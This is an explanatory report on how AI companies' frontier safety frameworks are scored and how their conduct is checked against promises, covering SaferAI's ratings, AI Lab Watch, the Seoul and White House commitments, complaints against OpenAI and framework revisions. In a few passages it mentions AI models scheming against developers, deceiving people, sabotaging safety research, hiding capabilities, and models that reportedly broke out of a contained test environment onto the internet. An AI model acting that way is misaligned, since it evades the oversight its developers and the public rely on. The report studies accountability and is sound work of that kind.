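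The companion table, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), gives Anthropic 28%, close to the 26% in SaferAI's paper. It splits the search for unknown risks into five criteria, while SaferAI's paper uses two. Stelling and colleagues have said they will keep their method fixed from now on. If they do, readers will be able to compare the next round of ratings with those in the paper, unlike the 2024 grades.

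### Where the criteria come from and how much each one counts

SaferAI turned to older industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, because it thought the AI companies had ignored them. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* points out that the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not explicitly refer to the literature on risk management, which other industries had refined for decades. According to the paper, the policies therefore lacked a stated limit on acceptable risk, any numerical estimate of risk, and a systematic way of finding risks. In February 2025 Campos and several colleagues published a fuller scheme that adapts those industries' standards to AI companies, and SaferAI took its 65 criteria from it.

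The criteria fall into four dimensions, and each dimension supplies a quarter of the total:

| Dimension | What a company should set out | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which dangers it considers, how it looks for new ones, and how each could lead to harm | 9 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it will accept, and the measurable thresholds that follow from that | 15 |
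| Risk treatment | Its security and safeguards, evidence that they work, and continued monitoring | 21 |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges, who audits, and what it discloses | 20 |

Because the dimensions count equally but contain different numbers of criteria, some criteria weigh far more than others. The two heaviest, each worth 5% of the total, cover which known risks a framework includes and why it leaves others out. The lightest, a promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, is worth less than 0.2%, though many readers would think it important.

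SaferAI chose the weights based on its own view of what matters most for managing risk. Another group could weight the same 780 scores (65 criteria for each of twelve companies) differently and get a different ranking.

### From a passage of text to a percentage

For each criterion, SaferAI has a short checklist of what the framework should contain, and its researchers choose one of seven marks. The steps are smaller near the ends of the scale because SaferAI wanted to separate a subject that a company ignores from one that it barely mentions. The criterion on how often a company repeats its tests shows most of the range:

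| Mark | Meaning | Companies with this mark for test frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned | Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged | Google DeepMind, which promises "regular" tests without an interval |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with few details | None |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps | G42, Magic |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps | Microsoft, which will retest at least every six months |
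| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive | Naver, which will test every three months or when performance has grown sixfold |
| 100% | The highest possible standard | Anthropic, which sets intervals by both time and computing power |

METR marked evaluation frequency as present for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, but SaferAI gave all three 0% for it. METR looked for concrete timelines for testing, while SaferAI looked for a schedule for repeating the tests as time passes and models grow. Still, a 0% is supposed to mean that the framework doesn't mention the subject at all, so these three scores look a little harsh.

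SaferAI gives lower scores for discretionary language. If a company writes that it "may" do something, nobody can later show that it broke its word. SaferAI considers this a failure because one of the main purposes of a framework is to settle what will happen before the danger arrives. For example, OpenAI and G42 both describe having outsiders check their safeguards against misuse but leave it to their own judgement whether to do so, and each received 25%.

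On some criteria, a company can offset weak internal measures with outside review. For example, if independent experts verify that a company's security is sufficient, SaferAI can replace the score for the company's own measures and proof with the score for that verification, if the verification score is higher. The reasoning is that an auditor who sees what a company actually does can hold it accountable even where its public promises are weak.

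One researcher initially scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency across companies and sound reasoning. The team published a written justification for every score, usually with quotations, so a company that disagrees with a score can look up the reason and dispute it. The justifications total more than 100,000 words, or about 130 per score.

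SaferAI assesses whether a framework describes a process, without judging whether the process is well designed. Its ratings are therefore best understood as measuring how complete, specific and firm a framework is. A framework that scores badly is probably inadequate, but one that scores well could still be unsafe. For example, a company could earn a high mark for defining its thresholds but set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or it could promise an outside audit but hire an auditor without the necessary expertise.

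### Working out Anthropic's 34%

Anthropic's score for risk identification, for example, combines scores for known risks (weighted at 40%), unknown risks (20%) and risk modelling (40%). A risk model is a step-by-step account of how a danger could lead to harm.

| Part | Criterion | Weight | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks | Covers the main risks in the literature | 50% | 50% |
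| | Justifies leaving any out | 50% | 25% |
| Unknown risks | Searches for them internally | 70% | 0% |
| | Has outsiders search for them | 30% | 0% |
| Risk modelling | Publishes risk models for every danger it tracks | 40% | 25% |
| | Has a sound modelling method (three criteria) | 40% | 21.25% |
| | Has outsiders validate the models | 20% | 50% |

The 21.25% for method is itself an average. Anthropic received 25% for defining its method (weight 70%), 0% for feeding the results of adversarial testing back into its risk models (15%), and 25% for putting the most severe and probable risks first (15%). The rest is arithmetic:

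- Modelling method: 0.7 × 25 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.15 × 25 = 21.25
- Known risks: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 25 = 37.5
- Unknown risks: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0
- Risk modelling: 0.4 × 25 + 0.4 × 21.25 + 0.2 × 50 = 28.5
- Risk identification: 0.4 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 28.5 = 26.4

Each score reflects SaferAI's judgement of a passage in a company's framework. Anthropic scored 25% on justifying exclusions, partly because SaferAI found no good explanation of why the company gave cyberattacks a lower priority than other dangers. It scored 50% on outside validation because it expected security audits to include an independent check of its threat modelling, but had no equivalent for its main risks, such as biological weapons.

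SaferAI gave Anthropic 26% (rounded) for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, 41% for risk treatment and 49% for risk governance. The four scores average 34.25%, which SaferAI reports as 34%.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, in second place, is only one point, which is too small to make much of. If the reviewers had given Anthropic 25% instead of 50% for covering the main risks, its total would have fallen by 1.25 points, roughly enough to put OpenAI first. SaferAI's scale separates these two marks by the words "partially" and "moderately", and its researchers accept that the boundary is not always sharp.

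### The twelve scores

| Company | SaferAI's overall score | METR's elements present (out of nine) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 9 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 9 |
| G42 | 24% | 9 |
| Meta | 21% | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 9 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 9 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8 |
| xAI | 16% | 6 |
| Nvidia | 16% | 5 |
| Magic | 11% | 7 |
| Naver | 10% | 5 |
| Cohere | 8% | 4 |

The two columns agree fairly well about which frameworks are thin. SaferAI's scores are more informative about the companies at the top, because they separate six that METR's marks leave tied. Microsoft's framework has all nine of METR's elements, as Anthropic's does, but its score is little more than half of Anthropic's. (SaferAI helped G42, in third place, to write its framework.)

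The median score is 18%, which falls between "barely acknowledged" and "partly addressed" on SaferAI's scale. No company reached 50% in any of the four dimensions. These low scores reflect how strict the standard is as well as how the companies performed.

The frameworks lost some marks for leaving out dangers. Most companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and few explain why they chose those. No company scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios. xAI broke the making of a biological or chemical weapon with AI assistance into five steps, which SaferAI considered the best example in the industry.

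Companies did worse at stating how much risk they will accept, even though pledge II is about this. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's figures are lower, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and cover only misuse. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would consider unacceptable. SaferAI would like companies to set a limit such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. None of the twelve has set one in that form, and all received 0% on the criterion.

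Companies also lost marks for vague thresholds. Several promise to act when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, without defining "meaningful". OpenAI set a more exact threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Progress as large as the step from its o1 model to o3 would have to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace would have to last for several months. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as the highest acceptable success rate for jailbreaks, the tricks users try to get past a model's refusals.

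Security scores varied more than those for any other kind of safeguard. Amazon scored 74% for nearly three pages on matters such as encryption standards, while Naver and xAI scored 0%. Measures against a model escaping human control scored lowest, with a median of 6%.

SaferAI also deducted marks for thresholds that depend on competitors. Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so the same model might pass once a rival had released something similar. SaferAI worries that when one company lowers its standards, the others will too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Both points seem partly right, but a fixed threshold makes it easier for outsiders to check a company's conduct.

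### What a company could score by copying its peers

SaferAI calculated a peer ceiling to find out how much of its standard companies could already meet. It took the highest score any company had received on each of the 65 criteria, then combined these scores using the usual weights, as if they all belonged to one company.

For risk identification, the imaginary company would copy OpenAI's coverage of known risks and its reasons for exclusions, and Meta's modelling method. It would also copy Cohere's process for ranking risks by severity and probability, which is the clearest even though Cohere comes last overall. The imaginary company would score 47%, compared with a best actual score of 32%.

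| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The 28% ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation is almost certainly too low. It equals OpenAI's own score, which would be correct only if no other company beat OpenAI on any criterion in that dimension, and several did. SaferAI's appendix gives ceilings of 23% and 48% for the dimension's two parts, which are weighted 35% and 65%, so the combined ceiling is about 39%. Using that figure raises the overall ceiling to 54%, which matches the paper's abstract. With either figure, a company that adopted the best existing text for every criterion would score about three times the median.

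Companies outside SaferAI's leading group of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta received the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI suggests that the leaders may have something to learn from smaller developers. It also suggests that a company may find it easy to make ambitious promises if it doesn't expect to build a model dangerous enough to trigger them.

The peer ceiling is biased slightly upward, because the highest of twelve scores will sometimes be too generous. It also rests on the assumption that one company could adopt all of these provisions together. Since the provisions are only passages of text, it is easy to believe a company could include them all in its framework, but harder to believe it could carry them all out.

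### Is the standard fair to a young industry?

Nuclear power and aviation developed their rules over decades and after a number of disasters. An AI company could reasonably object that a low mark for not estimating the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic reflects the state of the science, because nobody yet knows how to make that estimate. Cohere similarly leaves several catastrophic risks out of its framework, arguing that research on them is still immature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), whose authors include SaferAI's Henry Papadatos, also describes a field without a stable scientific consensus, but adds that frontier companies' practices are often out of line with established risk management.

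SaferAI accepts much of the objection. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria "an aspirational benchmark" and write that low scores may be natural at this stage. They chose a demanding standard to show how far AI companies are from normal practice in other high-risk industries. Regulators and investors may expect a framework to provide the same assurance as a risk management plan in those industries, and they ought to know if it can't. Campos also argued to Chow, more broadly, that industries with very different hazards have ended up with very similar principles.

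SaferAI's other reply to the objection that the field is too young is the peer ceiling. A company that scores 18% cannot easily blame the field's youth when its competitors have already written the provisions it lacks. This argument is strong for security, where companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, and for governance, where banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors. It is weaker for risk analysis and evaluation, where even the best existing provisions fall far short of the standard, and SaferAI suggests that the methods needed may not exist yet.

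The ceiling can also make the excuse look stronger than it is, because a criterion that every company has neglected lowers the ceiling even if the practice is easy. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently. That promise requires no scientific advance, and a company could add it to its framework in one sentence. A limit on acceptable risk is a harder case because telling whether a model exceeds it is an unsolved scientific problem, but a company could still choose the limit now.

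## Checking whether companies did what they promised: AI Lab Watch and conduct tracking

SaferAI's scores describe what a framework commits a company to do. Checking whether the company did it requires comparing the framework with the company's conduct at each release. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher worried that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 to track what companies were doing about safety, and stopped maintaining the website in September 2025. In 2026 The Midas Project took up individual cases, and it has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its framework.

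### Promises and practices on AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch's commitments page collected promises relevant to AI safety and extreme risks, and Stein-Perlman asked readers to report any that were missing. The scorecard graded what companies were doing, whether or not they had promised to do it. The scorecard was not connected to the commitments page, so a company could break a promise listed there without losing points.

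When it announced the commitments page, AI Lab Watch urged companies to distinguish their plans from binding commitments. If a company doesn't label a statement as one or the other and later abandons it, a checker can't tell whether the company broke its word or just changed its mind. AI Lab Watch also recommended conditional commitments, which would apply only if certain warning signs appeared or if all the other leading companies agreed to do the same. These are easier for a company to make, but harder to check, because someone also has to establish whether the condition was met.

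Stein-Perlman also judged compliance with the Seoul commitments directly. On 21 May 2024, the day the companies signed, Stein-Perlman (2024), in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, went through the pledges and noted which companies were already keeping them:

| Pledge | Stein-Perlman's assessment in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Google and Anthropic did this well for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI probably did, but had not published details. Meta did some of it, and nobody else did any. |
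| II. Set thresholds | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had general thresholds. Only Anthropic had largely turned one into specific tests. |
| III. Describe safeguards | The same three companies had said something about safeguards, without clear details. |
| IV. Act when a model reaches a threshold | Anthropic promised to pause until its safeguards were in place, OpenAI to pause as a "last resort", and Google to make a plan. |
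| V. Keep investing | "Too meta to evaluate" |
| VI. Adhere, with governance to match | "Too meta to evaluate" |
| VII. Be transparent | OpenAI was "clearly failing". |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | No company had done so explicitly. |

Stein-Perlman wrote these comments "off the top of my head" from public information and invited corrections, so they carry less weight than a systematic review. The companies had until February 2025 to publish a framework, so most of the gaps were not breaches. The comments are more useful as a baseline, showing that only three companies had made any visible progress on thresholds by the day of signing.

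The harsh verdict on OpenAI concerned a promise it had made before Seoul to publish a high-level scorecard of its models' risks. When it released GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI said it had evaluated the model under its Preparedness Framework and found no more than "Medium" risk. It published neither the scorecard nor the evaluations behind that rating, so outsiders could not check it.

Stein-Perlman declined to judge pledge VI, on risk governance. That was probably the right decision for someone working from public documents, but it left the website devoted to companies' conduct without a verdict on the one pledge that is explicitly about adherence. Stein-Perlman also complained that people paid almost no attention to whether companies were following their frameworks, and tended to treat having a safety plan as enough.

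### What the scorecard measured

The 2024 scorecard had categories for risk assessment, deployment, training, security, internal governance and alignment research, among others. An early critic objected that it gave many points for voluntary promises, which a company can easily break, and asked why the governance category gave none for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. Stein-Perlman replaced this scorecard in May 2025 and rewrote the content from scratch, so comparing a company's 2024 and 2025 scores doesn't reveal whether its practices improved.

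In the new version, Stein-Perlman (2025) graded seven companies, six of which had signed at Seoul. The exception is DeepSeek. These are the scores, in per cent, for six of the categories:

| What companies should do | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 44 | 29 | 34 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
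| Prepare for models that scheme against their developers | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Publish safety research and help outside researchers | 70 | 52 | 35 | 25 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse | 14 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prepare to protect model weights and code from the most capable attackers | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

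Stein-Perlman weighted the categories, and the criteria within them, by how much they currently mattered for safety and how much they revealed about a company. Stein-Perlman called the weights and many of the scores "largely judgment calls" and said the words on the site deserved more trust than the numbers. In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader asked what a score of 100% or 50% would mean. Stein-Perlman defended the numbers there as "much better than nothing", and one of the website's designers added that they helped readers find the interesting parts of a lot of text.

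Companies scored highest for publishing safety research, which is public by its nature, and close to zero for security. The low security scores are probably due mainly to the standard, which was protection against top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. A company could be fairly secure by ordinary standards and still score nothing. Companies also have good reasons to keep quiet about their security, which may have lowered their scores further.

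As with SaferAI's ratings, a low score here doesn't show that a company broke a promise. For example, a company with 2% in the scheming category may have kept every pledge it made, because the Seoul text doesn't mention scheming, an omission Stein-Perlman regretted in 2024. None of the six categories in the table covers internal governance.

### The steps of a conduct check, and Grok 4

A conduct check tests one promise at a time, in five steps:

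1. Isolate the promise, copying the exact wording in force at the time and its date.
2. Find the event that triggers it, such as a release or a test result that crosses a threshold.
3. Look for the promised act wherever the company would normally report it.
4. Read the text again for exceptions that might excuse the company.
5. Record the result and the evidence for it: kept, kept late, broken, disputed or impossible to tell.

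Checkers need the option of "impossible to tell" because companies can keep or break many of their promises without leaving any public trace.

xAI's release of Grok 4 is a good test of the method. The release date is easy to establish, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists it as 9 July 2025. xAI did not publish a model card with the model. (A model card, which some companies call a system card, is a document that describes a model and reports the results of its safety tests.) It published one in August.

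It is harder to find a promise that required xAI to publish a model card in July. xAI's own framework is little help, because the version METR had compared that spring was only a draft. At Seoul, xAI had affirmed the practice of publicly reporting its models' capabilities and limitations, and under pledge VII it had promised to be publicly transparent about how it carried out the other pledges. Neither passage mentions model cards or sets a deadline. The signatories did not write down that safety information should come out with the model, though many people in the field treat that as the norm.

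The exceptions in pledge VII for risk and commercial secrecy would not help xAI much here. Because xAI published a model card in August, it can't easily argue that any model card would have been too dangerous or too revealing in July.

The fairest result for the reporting promise is "kept late", with a note that the text set no deadline. For pledge I, which required xAI to assess the model's risks before deploying it, the result depends on when the tests took place. A model card published after release can show that a company tested its model, but unless it dates the tests, it can't show that the company finished them before the public got access. Only xAI's staff would know whether anyone had reviewed the results by 9 July, or had the authority to delay the release.

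### Two complaints against OpenAI in 2026

The Midas Project's complaints concern more binding promises, because California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it since January 2026. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

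The first complaint, in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

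OpenAI did not dispute that the model had reached the threshold. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous.

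The Midas Project also questioned the claim about autonomy, pointing out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

On the public evidence, this case should be classed as disputed. OpenAI's reading of the rule may be right, but The Midas Project has the stronger argument about timing. If a company explains an unclear safety rule only on the day it releases a model that may have triggered it, outsiders can't tell whether the company always meant that or chose the reading to suit the release. If OpenAI had revised the framework a month earlier, critics would have had little to complain about. The Midas Project's Tyler Johnston made much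 the same point about SB 53, which lets companies choose their own safety plan and change it as needed, so long as they don't violate it or lie about it.

The complaint of September 2026 is simpler to check. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document SB 53 requires, with a section on risk tiers covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that under this framework OpenAI assesses each new model in all four categories and assigns it a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards it needs. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of the three system cards mentions the tiers.

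OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations. OpenAI did publish assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which answers part of the complaint. Astra's "Critical" rating for cyberattacks gives the public at least as much information as a tier would have. But according to The Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so OpenAI had published nothing that could substitute for a tier in that category. The gap is awkward because OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and reached the internet.

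An outsider can confirm in a few minutes that the tiers are missing from the system cards. This is strong evidence that OpenAI failed to publish them, but weak evidence that it failed to assess its models, since it could have assigned the tiers in internal documents.

When Nolan asked about the February complaint, California had not publicly resolved it, and the attorney general's office said it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project based its complaints on the California law rather than the Seoul commitments, but the missing tiers are also relevant to pledge II, to check whether models have crossed thresholds, and pledge VII, to be transparent about it.

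Both complaints concern OpenAI, but this does not mean that other companies keep their promises better. A watchdog can catch a broken promise only if the promise was specific and the company has published enough for others to check. Signatories with no framework therefore cannot be caught breaking one.

### Scoring sixteen companies on their White House promises

A more systematic approach is to check many companies against the same list. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight voluntary commitments that AI companies began making to the US government in July 2023. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. Nine of them also signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and a tenth, Nvidia, joined later.

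The researchers found that the wording of the commitments gave no clear way to tell whether a company had fulfilled them. They divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a word-for-word excerpt. The commitment on testing models for flaws, for example, became three indicators: whether the company tests internally, whether it uses outside testers, and whether the tests cover the listed risks. For each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, they searched the company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, partly by hand and partly with an AI search tool. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so that companies controlled their own scores by deciding what to disclose.

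The sixteen companies scored 54% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

A company received a 1 if the researchers found enough public evidence that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a 0 may have kept its promise without telling anyone. Only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to report publicly, so companies could keep the other seven without disclosing anything. The "54%" is therefore better read as the share of promises with enough public evidence of compliance than as the share companies kept.

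Nondisclosure would matter more under the Seoul commitments, because pledge VII calls for public transparency about all of the first six pledges. A company that discloses nothing about its risk assessments or governance has a problem with pledge VII even if its internal practice is excellent. The exceptions for risk and commercial secrecy let companies withhold some information, particularly about security, but they don't excuse disclosing nothing.

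The results for model weights also depend heavily on what evidence a checker accepts. Meta scored zero in the White House study, yet METR marked weight security as present in Meta's framework. Timing explains at least part of the difference, because Meta published its framework in February 2025, after the researchers' cutoff. METR also checked only whether a framework contained such measures. Some of the other zeros reflect the design of the commitments more than the companies' conduct, because the White House asked for the same protection of model weights from firms that mostly don't develop models. The researchers recommended tailoring future commitments to what each company does.

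### Why vague and internal promises defeat the method

Checking a company's conduct against a promise works only if the promise is specific enough to break. One of the 30 White House indicators is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. Almost any large company can produce a document suggesting that it does, and it is hard to imagine a document that would show it doesn't. Splitting a vague promise into yes-or-no questions makes the scoring more consistent, but the questions are still as vague as the promise.

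The frameworks have the same weakness, only partly because of discretionary language. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards rather than name them in advance, so once a model has crossed a threshold, a checker has no specific safeguards to look for. Most companies also leave it unclear who makes the final decision on significant steps such as pausing development.

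Promises about a company's internal practices can be hard for outsiders to check even when the wording is exact. For example, the White House commitments included a programme to detect insider threats, but a careful company may well decide not to describe its programme. As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, setting out what they did about each part and what they would have done anyway. The disclosures should also be verifiable, since outsiders would otherwise still have to take the company's word.

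Some promises about governance are specific enough for outsiders to check. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed an agreement with California's attorney general that gave the nonprofit controlling the company a year to add one director who did not also sit on the company's board. The promise set a number and a deadline, and the appointment would be public. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that graded OpenAI on the agreement a year later, recorded that the nonprofit met the requirement on 9 September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety.

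The website concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent, because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards. The attorney general had asked for one more independent director, and OpenAI added one. It remains unclear whether two such directors can change a decision about releasing a model, which is the more important question for risk governance.

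Few frameworks even contain a promise of that kind. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic documented a position similar to a dedicated risk executive, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Pledge VI would therefore be hard to check for most signatories, because they have made no specific promise about governance to compare their conduct against.

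## Keeping a rating current when frameworks and laws change

A rating describes one version of a framework, and companies revise their frameworks often. METR's archive lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Each revision can make a published score outdated and change the promises a checker should compare the company's conduct with.

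The Seoul commitments allow a company's approach to evolve with the science, provided the company is open about the change and publishes its reasons. A revision is therefore not a breach in itself, even if it weakens a safeguard. But a signatory that changes its approach without explaining why has arguably broken a commitment.

To keep a rating current, a checker compares the old and new versions of a framework passage by passage and rescores the criteria that the changes affect. Stelling and colleagues did this for the two companies that revised their frameworks during the assessment, xAI and Google DeepMind, and then reviewed the other companies' scores for consistency.

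The checker also has the harder task of judging whether each change corrects a mistake or retreats from a promise. A company may drop a commitment because it was badly designed, or simplify its public text while tightening its internal rules. Stelling and colleagues accept both possibilities but point out that outsiders can't easily tell either from a real weakening unless the company publishes a change log with its reasons.

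### What xAI and Google DeepMind changed

xAI replaced its draft of February 2025 with a finished framework in August. Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 of its framework to version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues list the changes that lowered each company's scores:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside red teams (people who attack a system to find its flaws) will test the safeguards | xAI "may" give such teams, or government agencies, unredacted copies of its publications | Outside verification of safeguards, outside replication of tests, external audit |
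| xAI | "Would" for its commitments, and immediate notice to law enforcement | "May" throughout, including "may notify" | Outside verification of safeguards, external audit, escalation procedures, information sharing |
| Google DeepMind | Names three councils that review risk | An "appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge |
| Google DeepMind | Lists the evidence to monitor after release, such as misuse incidents | "Post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of safeguards |
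| Google DeepMind | The company "will" update its safety case (its argument that a model is safe enough) | It "may" do so if it considers this necessary | Monitoring of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | More exact thresholds, such as AI research at twice the pace of 2020–2024 | Vaguer ones, such as "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Definition of thresholds, risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind | No comparison with competitors | A small increase in risk relative to competitors can justify a release | Risk tolerance |

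xAI's change on outside testing is hard to see as a correction. Reading a company's documents is no substitute for attacking its safeguards, and the new text doesn't oblige xAI to share even the documents. xAI could reply that the February version was only a draft, so it never adopted the stronger wording. In that case, though, xAI had no finished framework until six months after the Seoul deadline.

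The timing also counts against xAI. Stelling and colleagues note that the draft contained specific capability thresholds, although METR found that some of its figures were placeholders. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack ability, and the version xAI published in August omitted them. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a published explanation would have helped settle the question.

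The earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council, while the new one refers to an "appropriate governance function". Almost any body could fit that description, so outsiders can no longer check whether the right one reviewed a model. The change may be innocent, since a company might reasonably avoid naming committees that it expects to reorganise. The provision on competitors is a more serious change because it gives the company a new ground for releasing a risky model.

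These losses barely affected the overall scores. Google DeepMind's stayed the same after the revision, and xAI's fell by only two points. With 65 criteria, each counts for about 1.5% of the total on average, so a drop from 50% to 25% on one criterion lowers the overall score by only about 0.4 points. Improvements on other criteria may also have offset such losses. Finding where a company has weakened its framework therefore requires checking the individual criteria.

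Two changes reduced Google DeepMind's score for monitoring whether its safeguards work, but its 75% was still the highest of any company.

A comparison also misses changes made before its starting point. OpenAI's first framework, which it labelled a beta, included a workstream dedicated to finding new categories of risk. The later version that SaferAI scored had no equivalent. OpenAI had dropped the workstream before SaferAI began tracking revisions, so the workstream does not appear in the before-and-after tables, and Stelling and colleagues mention it only in a footnote.

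### Anthropic's version 3 and the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment and separated the measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry.

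Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI, compared the versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, but that it had weakened its commitments about future models. For example, security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model had become a recommendation to the industry.

Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from its models and explain why the company decided to proceed.

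Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons, arguing that its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly passing them, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the highest safety requirements alone. It could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat the policy's purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made a more detailed case in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He explained that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to provide it in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar.

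This affected how Anthropic judged its own models. If it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to slow down or stop, which would hurt the company badly. Karnofsky expected little public benefit, because the evidence would probably be too ambiguous to persuade governments or competitors to act. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, although he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

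Karnofsky also argued that companies respond best to goals that are ambitious but achievable. The old policy had led Anthropic to make its models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons, because staff across the company knew this was a public goal that leadership supported. But the goals for later models seemed so remote that people had little idea what to do next.

The main criticism is that Anthropic broke a promise people had relied on. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled more than a dozen times Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Critics also pointed out that a commitment to pause means little if the company can rewrite it when it would have to pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, also treats the revision as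 a question of trust and discusses whether Anthropic broke promises.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund explain that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky acknowledged that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. In the LessWrong discussion, he added that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

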